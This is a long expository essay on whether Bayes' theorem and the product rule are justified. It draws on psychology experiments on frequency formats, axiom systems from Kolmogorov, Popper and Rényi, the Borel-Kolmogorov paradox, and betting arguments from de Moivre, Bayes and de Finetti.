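One explanation for the advantage of counts is evolutionary. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people. Ten had a certain disease, and 8 of those showed a symptom, as did 95 of the people without the disease. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs to remember only the 8 and the 95 to judge how likely the disease is. Our ancestors learned case by case long before anyone invented percentages, and on this account the human mind is adapted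 to counts.

According to the rival nested-sets account, people are good at reasoning about sets and subsets in general, and counts happen to make the subsets easy to see. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer say the two accounts differ over whether people process frequencies automatically or analyze sets deliberately. Chapman and Liu's result fits deliberate analysis better, since an automatic capacity should not depend much on skill with numbers.

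Girotto and Gonzalez (2001), in *Solving probabilistic and statistical problems*, ran seven studies to test whether people need frequencies at all. They described a person who has 4 chances out of 100 of having an infection. Three of those 4 chances go with a positive test, and so do 12 of the 96 chances of not having it. Some students had to say directly how many chances out of how many a man called Pierre has of being infected if he tests positive. Others had to say how many of Pierre's 100 chances go with a positive result, and then how many of those go with infection. The right answer is 3 out of 15. Other students received the same numbers as counts of people. Barbey and Sloman give the shares of correct answers:

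| | Single question | Question in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chances for one person | 8% | 43% |
| Counts of people | 18% | 58% |

The form of the question mattered far more than whether the problem used chances or counts, which made no statistically reliable difference. Counts also lost their advantage when they came from separate samples and so were not nested (no number was part of another). None of the 20 students who saw such counts found the answer. In an experiment by the psychologist Macchi, 40% of participants succeeded with nested counts and 33% with nested probabilities for a single case, but only 3% with counts that were not nested.

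In a commentary on Barbey and Sloman's review, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that "chances" are the same whole numbers as natural frequencies and require the same calculation, so their theory predicts the same benefit. They had made a similar point with colleagues in *Representation Facilitates Reasoning* (2002). Barbey and Sloman answered that a chance is not an observation. Four of the 52 cards in a pack, for example, are aces whether or not anyone has ever drawn one. The two sides agreed on the arithmetic, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage said they had never derived their predictions from evolution. In a response to their commentators, Barbey and Sloman found general agreement that it helps to make the relations among the sets visible.

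The experiment with chances is of limited use in the dispute over Bayes' theorem. It shows that people can follow the reasoning without any record of frequencies, since nobody could observe Pierre's 100 chances. But 100 equal chances are very like Laplace's equally possible cases, so someone who believes the theorem is about counting possibilities could welcome the result.

Diagrams are harder to explain for someone who thinks the theorem rests on counting cases. Sloman and colleagues gave 25 people a problem in ordinary probabilities with a drawing of nested circles to represent the sets, and 48% solved it, against 20% in a comparable group without the drawing. One of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students, who did not know the theorem, solved problems by drawing a beam and cutting it up. For the doctor's test, his method would start with a beam one metre long, with the last 10 millimetres standing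 for disease. He keeps 80% of those, or 8 millimetres, and 10% of the other 990, or 99 millimetres. The answer is 8 millimetres out of the 107 he has kept. He reaches the same result by comparing lengths, without dividing the beam into equal cases. This is only one student, but his method shows that a person can grasp the theorem through any quantity that has parts.

Even young children can reason about subsets. In another commentary on the same review, the two psychologists behind the experiment with chances describe a bag of four round chips, all black, and four square chips, three white and one black. Children of about five bet that a chip drawn from the bag will be black, but switch to white when they hear that it is square. They also succeed with a one-time event, in which a troll has hidden a chocolate in one animal's bag.

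Unlike most of the word problems, these tasks require a person to change her mind, so they come closer to testing the rule of conditioning. But the test is coarse. Once the round chips are ruled out, conditioning gives white a probability of 3/4, but a child who gave it 0.6 or 0.9 would place the same bet. The children rule out what the evidence excludes and favour the larger remaining group, but nobody tested whether they keep the remaining possibilities in their old proportions.

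### Whether people calculate the ratio

In all of these problems, people work out a number from other numbers they are given. In ordinary life, people judge how likely one thing is given another without any figures. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, asked whether people do this by dividing their probability for both A and B by their probability for B, as the ratio formula would suggest.

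The researchers showed Princeton students sets of 20 coloured shapes, for one second at a time and in shuffled positions, so that nobody could count them. On separate occasions, each student estimated the probability that a random shape from a set was red, that it was a red square, and that it was square assuming it was red. The students did not seem to notice that the sets were repeated. The researchers could then compare each student's direct estimate of the conditional probability with the ratio of that student's other two estimates.

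In their second experiment, with 45 students, they also asked for the probability that a shape was red and not square. This allowed them to calculate the ratio in another way, by replacing P(B) with the sum of its parts, P(A and B) + P(not-A and B). The averages were:

| True conditional probability | Direct answer | Ratio with P(B) | Ratio with the sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
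| 0.67 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.86 |

The direct answers were close to the truth. The ratio with P(B) was far too high, and in one row it exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. Averaging ratios exaggerates such gaps, but the ratio was also higher than the direct answer in about 82% of individual trials.

The two ratios would be equal if the students' probabilities obeyed the axioms. They differ because the students' estimates for the parts added up to more than their estimate for the whole. For the sets in the top row, they gave red shapes an average probability of 0.29, but gave red squares 0.17 and other red shapes 0.23, which add up to 0.40. This breaks the third axiom, on adding probabilities. Only 10% of the shapes in these sets were red squares, so a conditional probability calculated from these estimates would have been too high. Yet the students'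 direct answers averaged the correct 0.33.

In a third experiment, about future events rather than shapes, Zhao and colleagues asked 557 people online about pairs such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 (A) and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030 (B). Each person answered only one question about each pair, so the comparison is between group averages. The direct answers for A assuming B averaged 0.45. The ratio with P(B) averaged 0.91, while the ratio with the sum of the parts was much closer, at 0.50. Zhao and colleagues call the second ratio "remarkably accurate", but the match is looser for individual pairs. For one pair, the direct answer was 0.19 and the ratio was 0.37.

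They describe the study as preliminary. It counts against the idea that people ordinarily judge a conditional probability by making two separate estimates and dividing, but it doesn't establish what people do instead.

### From what is easy to what is justified

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage ask readers to imagine doing long division in Roman numerals. Hardly anyone could do it, yet the answer would be the same as in Arabic numerals. A notation can make a rule easy to follow without being the reason the rule is correct. So the sceptic cannot infer that only counting supports the product rule from the fact that counts are easier to follow. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage don't infer this either, and they write that nothing in Bayes' theorem dictates whether its probabilities concern single events or frequencies.

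But a Bayesian cannot use these experiments to defend the rule either. The researchers marked 7.8% as correct and 80% as a mistake because they assumed that a probability for one woman should obey the theorem. Anyone can check an answer in counts against the 103 women, but which credence is correct depends on the principle in dispute, so the success rate cannot show that the principle is right.

Zhao's experiments make it hard to accept the ratio formula as a description of everyday judgment, though Bayesians sometimes treat it as simply what everyone means by confidence in A on the supposition that B. Bayesians could answer that people often accept on reflection a rule that they break in quick estimates. The students who overestimated the red squares would surely have corrected themselves if allowed to count.

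That answer works for shapes because there is a display to check, but there is no display for the Mars landing. On average, people gave B a probability of 0.46, A assuming B 0.45, and both together 0.43. By the product rule, the last figure should be 0.45 × 0.46, or about 0.21. A person with these three credences could lower the last one, raise one of the others, or deny that they need to fit together. If she feels that they must fit, the feeling may come from picturing a set of cases and the part of it where B is true. She would then have the same feeling whether or not credences ought to follow the same rules as counts, so it is poor evidence that they should.

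Zhao and colleagues keep the two questions apart. They hold that one can justify the ratio formula independently of human psychology, and they mention fair betting rates and penalties for inaccurate estimates as two ways to do so.

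## Conditional probability as a definition, an axiom or a supposition

Even if everyday estimates cannot justify the product rule, a definition might. Andrei Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician who gave probability theory its standard axioms in 1933, defined the conditional probability of A given B as the ratio P(A and B)/P(B). Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives the product rule, and Bayes' theorem follows. On this approach, the theorem is as certain as the axioms and doesn't depend on counting cases.

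### How a rule became a definition

The definition of conditional probability is much younger than the multiplication rule. The statistician Glenn Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, traces the rule to Abraham de Moivre, who gave a betting argument for it in the eighteenth century. To find the probability that two events would both happen, de Moivre multiplied the probability of the first by the probability that the second would have "when the first shall have been consider'd as having happen'd". He built the probability of the combination from these two simpler ones, rather than starting with a probability for every combination of events. The second was just the probability of an event in the new situation of the game.

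According to Shafer, this "rule of compound probability" remained one of the basic rules of the subject until the middle of the twentieth century. Mathematicians then found it more convenient to start by assigning probabilities to all events, including combinations of events. Since P(A and B) and P(B) are then already given, P(A|B) need not be specified separately, and one can define it as their ratio.

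The language changed slowly too. George Boole used the phrase "conditional probability" once in 1854, perhaps by accident. Harold Jeffreys introduced the notation P(A|B) in 1931. The earliest text Shafer has found in which someone "conditionalizes" probabilities dates from 1957, and people began to speak of "updating" them only in the late 1970s. In 1901, Felix Hausdorff wrote of the probability of E relative to our present knowledge F, and he listed three ways in which that knowledge can change. The ratio formula fits only the first, in which we learn which of several possibilities is true. In the second, we discover a possibility we had overlooked, for example that space might not obey Euclid's geometry. In the third, we learn that F was wrong.

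The doctor in the worked example followed de Moivre's order when she multiplied 0.01 by 0.8 to get 0.008, the probability of having the disease and testing positive. If 0.8 were only a name for 0.008/0.01, she would have needed to know the 0.008 first.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), in *1 cool trick for defining conditional probability*, points out that one can also define P(A|B) first and then define P(A and B) as P(A|B) × P(B). In a postscript he adds that this is safe only if one builds up the probabilities in sequence. Choosing P(A|B) and P(B|A) separately can lead to errors, as it did in a theorem he published that turned out to be false.

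The doctor's judgments could be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose she keeps her 0.8 and 0.1 for a positive result with and without the disease, and adds that her credence in the disease is 0.5 given a positive result and 0.1 given a negative one. Each number is reasonable by itself, but she cannot consistently hold all four. To get 0.5 after a positive result she needs a prior of 1/9, and with that prior her credence after a negative result has to be about 0.03. When people judge conditional probabilities directly, the product rule is a claim about which judgments they can consistently combine, and a definition cannot make that claim true.

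### What a definition leaves open

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2003) argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that the ratio is an *analysis*, an attempt to capture a concept we already have, and so it can be wrong. He accepts the ratio as mere notation, which one could read aloud as "the probability of A slash B". But the philosophers who call it a definition go on to use it in theories of learning, evidence and decision, where they rely on what people already mean by "probable, given that". Frank Jackson, for example, insists that the formula is a definition and then appeals to our sense that the unions will very probably be pleased, given that unemployment drops sharply, a judgment that comes from knowing something about unions.

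A rival definition shows how little a definition settles. Take the doctor's four credences, square each one, and define the "squared share" of H in E as the square for "disease and positive" divided by the sum of the squares for both positive cells:

0.008² / (0.008² + 0.099²) = 0.000064 / 0.009865 ≈ 0.0065

Squared shares given E are never negative, add up to 1 and satisfy the addition axiom. They also have their own version of Bayes' theorem, which relates the squared share of H in E to that of E in H. This version is as certain as the original, but nobody would advise a doctor to lower her credence in the disease from 0.01 to 0.0065 because the test was positive.

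### The axioms of Popper and Rényi

Another approach is to treat conditional probability as the basic notion and write axioms for it directly. The philosopher Karl Popper did this in the 1950s. His axioms, in the version that Easwaran sets out, apply to all propositions A, B, C and D:

1. P(A|B) does not have the same value for every A and B.
2. If P(A|C) = P(B|C) for every C, then P(D|A) = P(D|B) for every D.
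3. P(A|A) = P(B|B).
4. P(A and B|C) is never greater than P(A|C).
5. P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C).
6. P(A|B) + P(not-A|B) = P(B|B), unless P(C|B) = P(B|B) for every C.

Popper proved that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 rather than assuming it. By the third axiom, P(A|A) is the same number k for every A. He showed that every other value lies between 0 and k, and that k equals its own square, so k must be 0 or 1. If k were 0, all the values would be 0, which would contradict the first axiom. He also derived the logic of "and" and "not" from the axioms, including the fact that "A and B" always has the same probability as "B and A". The exception in the sixth axiom is for conditions, such as contradictions, that give every proposition probability 1.

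The mathematician Alfréd Rényi published a different system in 1955. He worked with sets of possibilities and allowed only some of them, never the empty set, to serve as conditions. For any permitted condition B, his axioms are:

1. P(A|B) is never below zero, and P(B|B) = 1.
2. If no two of A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on can be true together, the probability given B that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities given B, even if the list is endless.
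3. P(A and B|C) = P(A|B and C) × P(B|C), if C and "B and C" are also permitted conditions.

Rényi did not require the set of all possibilities to be a permitted condition, so a system can satisfy his axioms without containing any unconditional probabilities. Easwaran notes that this suits actual frequencies, which are always relative to a reference class. All three axioms hold if the permitted conditions are the finite, non-empty groups of things and P(A|B) is the proportion of B's members that are also in A.

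Bayes' theorem follows from either system. Let K be any background condition. The fifth of Popper's axioms, or the third of Rényi's, gives

P(H and E|K) = P(H|E and K) × P(E|K)

P(E and H|K) = P(E|H and K) × P(H|K)

The left-hand sides are equal, so if P(E|K) is above zero,

P(H|E and K) = P(E|H and K) × P(H|K) / P(E|K)

If K is a tautology, which adds no information, this is the familiar formula.

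The proof is the same two lines as before, and it again starts from the product rule, which both systems include as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axioms and Some Theorems for Conditional Probability* (2025) comes closer to removing that rule. It gives a standard list of axioms, then a second list whose axioms are individually much weaker but together equivalent to the first. The second list replaces several equations with inequalities and, like Popper's, doesn't assume that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. But its last axiom still multiplies one conditional probability by another.

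Calling the product rule an axiom therefore states it without supporting it. This is not a fault in itself, since every proof needs assumptions, and the addition axiom for credences is also assumed. An axiom's consequences can also give some reason to accept it, and it is impressive that Popper could recover elementary logic from his axioms. But shares of a crowd and shares of a heap of ore obey these axioms too, as do the doctor's squared shares if one uses them throughout. The axioms exclude a mixture in which her unconditional probabilities are her actual credences and her conditional ones are squared shares. Someone who doubts that credences should fit together as the axioms require is asking why that mixture is wrong, and citing the fifth axiom only repeats that it is. An answer has to derive the product rule from premises that don't already contain it, as de Moivre tried to do with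 bets and Cox with conditions on reasoning.

### Credence on a supposition

If P(E|H) is not the ratio by definition, we need to know what it means before we can ask whether it should equal the ratio. The best-known answer comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. He imagined two people arguing about whether E will happen if H does, when both are unsure of H. They argue by "adding H hypothetically to their stock of knowledge", and their credence in E given H is how confident they are of E under that supposition.

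On this reading, the doctor's P(H|E) is her confidence that the patient is ill when she supposes that the result is positive. She also has a credence of 0.008 in "ill and positive" and 0.107 in "positive". The ratio formula is then a claim about how these three attitudes ought to be related, and it could be false.

The ratio formula is false for some kinds of supposition. Easwaran compares conditional probability to sentences like "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy then someone else did". If a person gives 0.97 to Oswald as the killer and 0.03 to somebody else, the ratio for "somebody else" given "not Oswald" is 0.03/0.03, or 1, which matches her confidence in the sentence. But she may have little confidence that if Oswald *hadn't* killed Kennedy, someone else *would have*, because she doubts that anyone else was waiting to do it. The formula fits the first sentence, where she supposes that Oswald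 actually wasn't the killer, but not the second, where she imagines history going differently.

Even for a supposition, the ratio formula needs an argument. When the doctor supposes that the result is positive, the formula follows only if she keeps the two positive cells of her table in their old proportion of 8 to 99. Keeping that proportion is natural, because she has only imagined a positive result and so has no new information that could favour one cell over the other. Mellor's pro rata rule relies on this assumption, which is easier to accept for something supposed than for something learned, because how a person learned it can matter. It is still an assumption about what a person should do, and the meaning of "suppose" does not guarantee it.

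*Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* (Sprenger 2019) uses Ramsey's idea to explain where likelihoods come from. Let H be the hypothesis that a die is fair. Everyone agrees that the probability of two sixes in two rolls, given H, is 1/36. H fixes this value directly. The ratio formula does not explain the agreement, because it divides the probability of "H and two sixes" by the probability of H, and H determines neither.

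For Sprenger, supposing H means considering only possible worlds in which the die behaves as H describes. In those worlds the physical chance of two sixes is 1/36, and a reasonable person matches her credence to a known chance. He lets the supposition override what she actually knows, so a person who is certain that the die is loaded can still suppose that it is fair and arrive at 1/36. This goes further than Ramsey, who only added H to what the two people already knew.

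That account works well for likelihoods, but the doctor wants P(H|E), the probability that the patient is ill given a positive test. Supposing that the test is positive does not give her a known chance that this patient is ill. To calculate P(H|E) from her likelihoods and her prior, she needs Bayes' theorem, which relies on the product rule. Sprenger accepts the ratio as a mathematical constraint and does not try to derive it.

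### Where the ratio has no value

For the person who is certain that the die is loaded, P(H) is zero. The ratio P(E and H)/P(H) is then 0/0, which has no value, although her credence of 1/36 on the supposition seems clear. Hájek bases his case against the ratio analysis on such mismatches. He proves that if there are uncountably many possibilities (too many to put in a numbered list), every assignment of probabilities has "trouble spots", which are genuine possibilities whose probability is zero, infinitely small, vague or missing.

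Easwaran thinks most of the problem cases are harmless. Suppose a person has only a vague credence that a Democrat will win the next presidential election. Her credence that an unrelated coin will land heads, given a Democratic win, is exactly 1/2, yet the ratio seems to require dividing by a vague number. But one can represent her vague credence by a set of precise ones, and the ratio is 1/2 for each. Easwaran also rejects the idea that the probability of tails given tails must still be 1 after one has seen the coin land heads. Nobody conditions on something completely ruled out, so he sees no clear meaning in asking for this probability. The loaded die is arguably the same kind of case, unless one follows Sprenger in allowing a supposition to override knowledge.

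He takes seriously the remaining cases, where a condition has probability zero but might still be true. Somebody picks a point at random on a globe. Given that it lies on the Greenwich meridian, the probability that it is in the northern hemisphere is surely 1/2. But the meridian has no area, so its probability is zero. Giving each meridian a tiny positive probability would not help, because fewer than a hundred of them can have a probability above 1/100, fewer than a thousand above 1/1,000, and so on, which leaves uncountably many with probability zero.

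Statisticians constantly condition on hypotheses that have probability zero. If a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with no value favoured, every exact value has probability zero. Yet if the coin lands heads 40% of the time, the probability of two heads in two tosses is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The ratio is undefined here because it would divide by zero, and Sprenger counts this as a further reason why conditional credence cannot be that ratio.

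Hájek concludes that we should take conditional probability as basic and analyse unconditional probability in terms of it. He rejects the ratio as a definition but keeps it as a constraint that holds whenever P(A and B) and P(B) have precise values and P(B) is above zero, so the product rule still holds in those cases. The doctor's P(E) is 0.107, so his objections do not affect her calculation. When P(B) is zero, the product rule holds only as 0 = P(A|B) × 0, which is true for any value of P(A|B).

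### One circle and three answers

The product rule permits any value in these cases, and common sense does not always determine which is right. For example, it supports more than one answer in the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox, which dates back to the nineteenth century.

A point is chosen at random on a globe, with equal areas equally probable. It turns out to lie on the circle formed by the Greenwich meridian and its continuation on the other side. How probable is it that the point is within 30° of the equator?

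The circle is 360° long. It crosses the equator twice, and 60° of its length at each crossing is within 30° of the equator. That makes 120° out of 360°, or 1/3.

But the probability on the circle can also be found as a limit, using regions that do have an area. One choice is the pairs of thin wedges between the circle and a neighbouring one through the same poles. The zone within 30° of the equator covers half the globe's surface, since the sine of 30° is 1/2, and by symmetry it covers half of every pair of wedges, however thin. The probability therefore stays at 1/2 as the wedges shrink to the circle. Points near the equator get more weight because the wedges are widest there and taper to nothing at the poles. Getting 1/3 in the same way requires a strip of even width along the whole circle.

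The wedges also don't have to meet at the North and South Poles. If we turn the globe's grid so that its poles lie at the two points where the circle crosses the real equator, the circle is still a pair of meridians on the new grid. But the stretches near the real equator are now at the narrow ends of the wedges, so their share is 1 minus the sine of 60°, or about 0.13.

| Regions that shrink to the circle | Probability of being within 30° of the equator |
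|---|---|
| Strips of even width | 1/3 |
| Wedges that meet at the North and South Poles | 1/2 |
| Wedges that meet where the circle crosses the equator | 0.13 |

Each answer suits a different way of learning that the point is on the circle. Suppose someone is about to learn which circle through the North and South Poles contains the point. Her present credence that it is within 30° of the equator is 1/2. If she planned to adopt 1/3 whichever circle she heard, she would know in advance that her credence was going to fall. *Conglomerability* rules this out by requiring an unconditional probability to lie within the range of the probabilities conditional on each member of a partition. It requires 1/2 for circles through the usual poles and 0.13 for circles through the other pair. If she instead learns how far the point lies from the Greenwich circle, and the distance is zero, the answer is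 1/3.

Kolmogorov's own solution, which Easwaran favours, was to make conditional probability depend on the proposition, the condition, and the partition from which the condition comes. Some statisticians find this unacceptable because they think a person who learns B must be able to respond to it without knowing what else she might have learned. Easwaran replies that every experiment has a partition, which is the set of its possible outcomes.

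Popper's system keeps P(A|B) as a function of A and B alone, but has to give up conglomerability for some partitions. It also doesn't determine which of the three answers is correct. If B has probability zero and neither "A and B" nor "B and not-A" counts as impossible, P(A|B) can take any value from 0 to 1 without violating an axiom. An axiomatic system can therefore guarantee that the probability exists, as Hájek wanted, without determining its value.

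### Two recent responses

The paradox can seem to threaten Bayesian statistics, where data often take exact values on a continuous scale. The physical scientists Mosegaard and Curtis argued in 2024 that Bayes' theorem is inadmissible for continuous quantities. Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, reply that statisticians condition on a variable, never on an isolated event of probability zero. Conditioning on a variable gives a family of answers, one for each value it could take, and statisticians then use the one for the value they observe.

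One of their examples is a waiting time, such as the wait for a bus. A statistician has a prior for the rate θ at which buses arrive, and the probability density of a wait of length y is θe^(−θy). (A density is a curve whose area over an interval gives the probability of that interval.) With their prior, in which the density of θ is 4θe^(−2θ), the theorem gives

p(θ|y) = ½ (y + 2)³ θ² e^(−(2 + y)θ)

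If time is in minutes, the expected rate is one bus a minute before the observation and half a bus a minute after a wait of four minutes. A wait of exactly four minutes has probability zero, but it belongs to a family of possible waits. It is natural to approximate it by short intervals around four minutes, and the ordinary ratio formula works for those. Changing the answer for that exact wait alone would not contradict any probability above zero, but two statisticians whose formulas differ only there will almost certainly never see data on which they disagree.

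For the globe, this means one can condition on longitude, or on distance from a given circle, but not on a circle alone. Yan and colleagues think we "should not even hope to define" a conditional probability given an event of probability zero without specifying such a variable.

Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, do define one, but they require the modeller to choose a way of measuring distance between possibilities as well as a prior. They then find the distribution that departs least from the prior while keeping the average squared distance from the condition below some limit, and let the limit shrink to zero. The result is unique where it exists. Measuring distance along the surface of the earth gives the point on the circle a probability of 1/3 of being within 30° of the equator. Measuring it on a flat map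 whose axes are latitude and longitude gives a probability of 1/2.

They also give an example that is described without geometry. Two independent quantities, X₁ and X₂, each follow the standard bell curve, and someone learns that they are equal. If she treats this as learning that their difference is 0, the density of X₁ is highest at 0, but if she treats it as learning that their ratio is 1, the density of X₁ at 0 is zero. The prior and the meaning of "equal" are the same in both cases.

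To test whether the choice of distance matters in practice, Trésor and Lukashchuk simulated an instrument that tracks an object's orientation. They kept only trials in which one angle was very close to a chosen value. In one version "close" meant a small angle in space, and in the other it meant a small difference between readings on a dial. In 2,000 trials at each noise level, they estimated a second angle from noisy data and checked how often their 90% intervals contained the true value. The intervals were reliable when the analysis used the same distance as the instrument but unreliable when it used the other, and the error grew with the noise.

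The simulation is convincing partly because it contains no event of probability zero. "Very close" describes a range with positive probability, so the ratio formula applies to it. The exact condition approximates that range, and the distance specifies which range it approximates. This also makes the two papers less opposed than they seem. Yan and colleagues object to bringing geometry into the meaning of an event, but both papers accept that a prior and a bare event of probability zero do not determine an answer, which also requires a description of what was measured.

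### Counting infinitely many cases

Going back to counting does not avoid this problem, because counting has it too when the cases are infinite. The problem does not arise for counting in a finite group, where a condition that nobody satisfies has no members to take a share of, but it would not arise for credences there either.

Easwaran shows that conglomerability can fail by sorting the whole numbers from 0 upwards into groups of three, each with one odd number and two even ones: 1, 0, 2, then 3, 4, 6, then 5, 8, 10, and so on. In the usual order, even and odd numbers alternate, so the share of even numbers approaches 1/2. If the numbers are listed group by group, each still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers approaches 2/3. If every number is equally likely to be drawn, the probability of an even number seems to be 1/2, yet given any one of the groups it is 2/3.

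Giving each number the same small weight does not avoid the problem. Equal positive weights would add up to more than 1, and zero weights add up to zero if one can sum an infinite list, as Rényi's second axiom allows. In his system one can count within any finite set of numbers, but one cannot condition on the set of all numbers, so the share of even numbers among them has no value.

Von Mises could reply that his sequences consist of trials, which happen in a definite order, so the limiting frequency is definite too. This reply works for a clinic that tests one patient after another. But for an infinite collection with no particular order, such as a set of possible worlds, someone has to choose an order before counting can give a share.

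## Deriving the product rule from bets

Mathematicians derived the product rule from the value of a bet long before anyone turned the ratio formula into a definition. In 1738 de Moivre reasoned about what he called expectations, which we can picture as tickets that pay a sum if some event happens. In one of his examples, a gambler will receive £90 if two events both happen. The first has a probability of 3/5 and the second a probability of 4/9. Once the first has happened, the prize depends only on the second, so the ticket is worth 4/9 of £90, or £40. At the start, the gambler has a 3/5 chance of something worth £40, so the ticket is worth 3/5 of £40, or £24. That is 4/15 of the prize, which is the product of 3/5 and 4/9.

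Neither event in this example affects the other. The reasoning also works when one does, provided that the second probability is the one that holds after the first event has happened. Suppose a ticket pays £1,000 if the doctor's patient is ill and tests positive. Someone with £8 can get the same payment in two steps:

1. She spends the £8 on a ticket that pays £800 if the patient is ill. The probability of illness is 0.01, so £8 is the right price.
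2. If the patient is ill, she spends the £800 on a ticket that pays £1,000 if the test is positive. For an ill patient that has a probability of 0.8, so £800 is the right price.

She ends up with £1,000 if both things happen and with nothing otherwise. A ticket that pays £1,000 if both happen is therefore worth £8, so the probability of both is 0.008, which is 0.01 × 0.8.

Neither step divides the illness or the test result into equally possible cases, but de Moivre used such cases to explain a ticket's value. If £100 will go to one of five people with equal chances, they could agree to share it, so each claim is worth £20, and a person who takes over two of the others' claims holds £60. A sceptic could fairly object that the argument already relies on counting cases when it explains the ticket's value, before either step.

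### Bayes's third proposition

Bayes avoided the objection by starting from the value of the ticket. *An Essay Towards Solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* defines the probability of an event as the value one ought to put on an expectation that depends on the event, divided by the value of the thing expected. If £10 is the right value for a ticket that pays £1,000 when the patient is ill, the probability of illness is 0.01.

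Bayes's friend Richard Price, who sent the essay to the Royal Society in 1763, explained in a covering letter that Bayes wanted to avoid a dispute about words. People use "probability" in several senses and apply it to past facts as well as future events, but everyone agrees that a ticket is worth more the likelier it is to pay. The definition therefore works for a patient who is already either ill or well. It doesn't involve counting cases, but it also doesn't specify what makes a particular value correct.

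Proposition 3 is the product rule for two "subsequent" events, meaning one comes after the other. Its proof needs only one bet. Let £P be the unknown value of the ticket that pays £1,000 if the patient is ill and tests positive.

1. If the patient proves to be ill, the ticket now depends on the test alone and is worth £800. The holder has gained 800 − P.
2. If the patient proves to be healthy, the ticket is worthless. The holder has lost P.
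3. In Proposition 2, Bayes showed that the probability of an event is to the probability of its failure as the holder's loss if it fails is to her gain if it happens. The probabilities here are in the ratio 10 to 990, so P : (800 − P) = 10 : 990.
4. It follows that P : 800 = 10 : 1,000, and P is 8.

Bayes proves Proposition 2 for a ticket that pays cash, but in the third step he applies it to a ticket that turns into another ticket. Like de Moivre, he treats a ticket worth £800 as equivalent to £800 in cash.

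### Bayes's fifth proposition

The doctor has to reason in the opposite direction, because the illness comes before the test result but she learns the result while the illness is still unknown. Proposition 5 covers this situation, and Bayes reached it through a game repeated from day to day.

Imagine that the clinic tests a new patient every day, with the same probabilities each time. A ticket pays £1,000 if the first patient to test positive is ill. While the results are negative, the ticket stays in force. Let £x be its value. The chance that today's patient is both ill and positive contributes £8. There is also a probability of 0.893 that today's result is negative, which would leave the holder tomorrow exactly where she is now, with a ticket worth £x. So

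x = 8 + 0.893x

and x = 8/0.107, or £74.77. This is Proposition 4. As a share of the prize, the value is the familiar 0.075.

Now suppose the holder learns that today's patient has tested positive, but not whether the patient is ill. Her ticket will pay if this patient is ill. In a corollary, Bayes argues that she has no reason to change the ticket's value, because she can infer only that today's patient will decide the bet. If she thought the ticket had lost value, it would be reasonable for her to pay to return to her former position. She would then have to pay again every time she heard of a positive result, which Bayes calls "evidently absurd". He finds it similarly absurd to think that the ticket has gained value. The ticket is therefore still worth £74.77, and the probability that this patient is ill is 8/107.

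The Victorian historian of mathematics Todhunter complained that Bayes had arrived at a simple result "by a strange process", and he preferred a note that Price added to the essay. Price reasoned that once a positive result is given, nobody has to pay for the chance of getting one, so a ticket on both events is worth the same as a ticket on the illness alone. The product rule then gives 0.008 = 0.107 × x, where x is the probability of illness given a positive result. Price's argument is shorter than Bayes's, but it uses the product rule with the test result as the first event, and Proposition 3 establishes the rule only for events taken in the order in which they happen. If Bayes noticed this gap, that would help explain his longer argument.

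### Where Shafer thinks the argument fails

Shafer (1982) concludes in *Bayes's Two Arguments for The Rule of Conditioning* that one can make the argument for Proposition 3 rigorous by drawing the events as a tree that branches at each step. He writes that the argument for Proposition 5 "does not stand up to scrutiny".

The patient's tree forks first into ill and healthy, and each of those branches forks into positive and negative. The probability of 0.8 applies at the point on the tree where the illness is settled but the test result is not. A ticket that pays if the patient is ill and tests positive has a value at every point on the tree. It is worth £8 at the start, £800 if the patient is ill and nothing if the patient is healthy. Proposition 3 compares these values.

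This tree has no position where the result is positive and the illness is still undecided, because the positive results lie at the ends of two separate branches. In his memoir *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer says that Bayes's argument at this point comes down to a judgment that learning of the positive result is independent of the uncertainties in a bet on illness that a negative result would have cancelled. A person may have good grounds for that judgment, but it does not follow from the mathematics.

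So the faulty step is the corollary's claim that the holder can infer only that today's patient will decide the bet. Suppose the laboratory phones to report every positive result from a healthy patient, but holds back half of those from ill patients for a second check. Among a thousand patients, it would make 99 calls about healthy people and 4 about ill ones. After a call, a ticket on that day's patient is worth about £39, while a fresh ticket starting tomorrow is worth £74.77. The holder would do well to pay up to £36 for an exchange, and there is nothing absurd about doing so after every call. Shafer has since generalised the point, requiring a protocol that specifies in advance what one might learn and when.

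The philosopher Swinburne (2002), in *Bayes's Theorem*, finds no such difficulty. He takes the product rule as an axiom and remarks that the two propositions in Bayes's result then need not be a first and a second event. He is right about credences held at one time, but Shafer's objection concerns the new value Bayes gives the ticket after the news arrives. Avoiding that objection would require a bet on illness, conditional on a positive result, that the doctor can price before she hears any news.

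### Called-off bets

De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, based his account of conditional probability on the *called-off bet*. In such a bet on illness, the buyer pays a price up front. If the test is positive, she receives 1 if the patient is ill and nothing if healthy. If the test is negative, the seller returns her money. Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* relates these outcomes to a logic with three truth values. The conditional "if positive, then ill" is true when the buyer wins, false when she loses, and neither when the bet is called off.

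De Finetti measured a person's credence in a proposition by the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if it is true. Her price for the called-off bet measures her conditional credence in the same way. *Teaching a university course on the mathematics of gambling* (2019) contrasts this with the usual method for cards. If the first card dealt is an ace, the usual method treats the other 51 cards as equally likely, so the probability of a second ace is 3/51. De Finetti's method starts from whatever prices the person has, so it doesn't require the cards to be equally likely.

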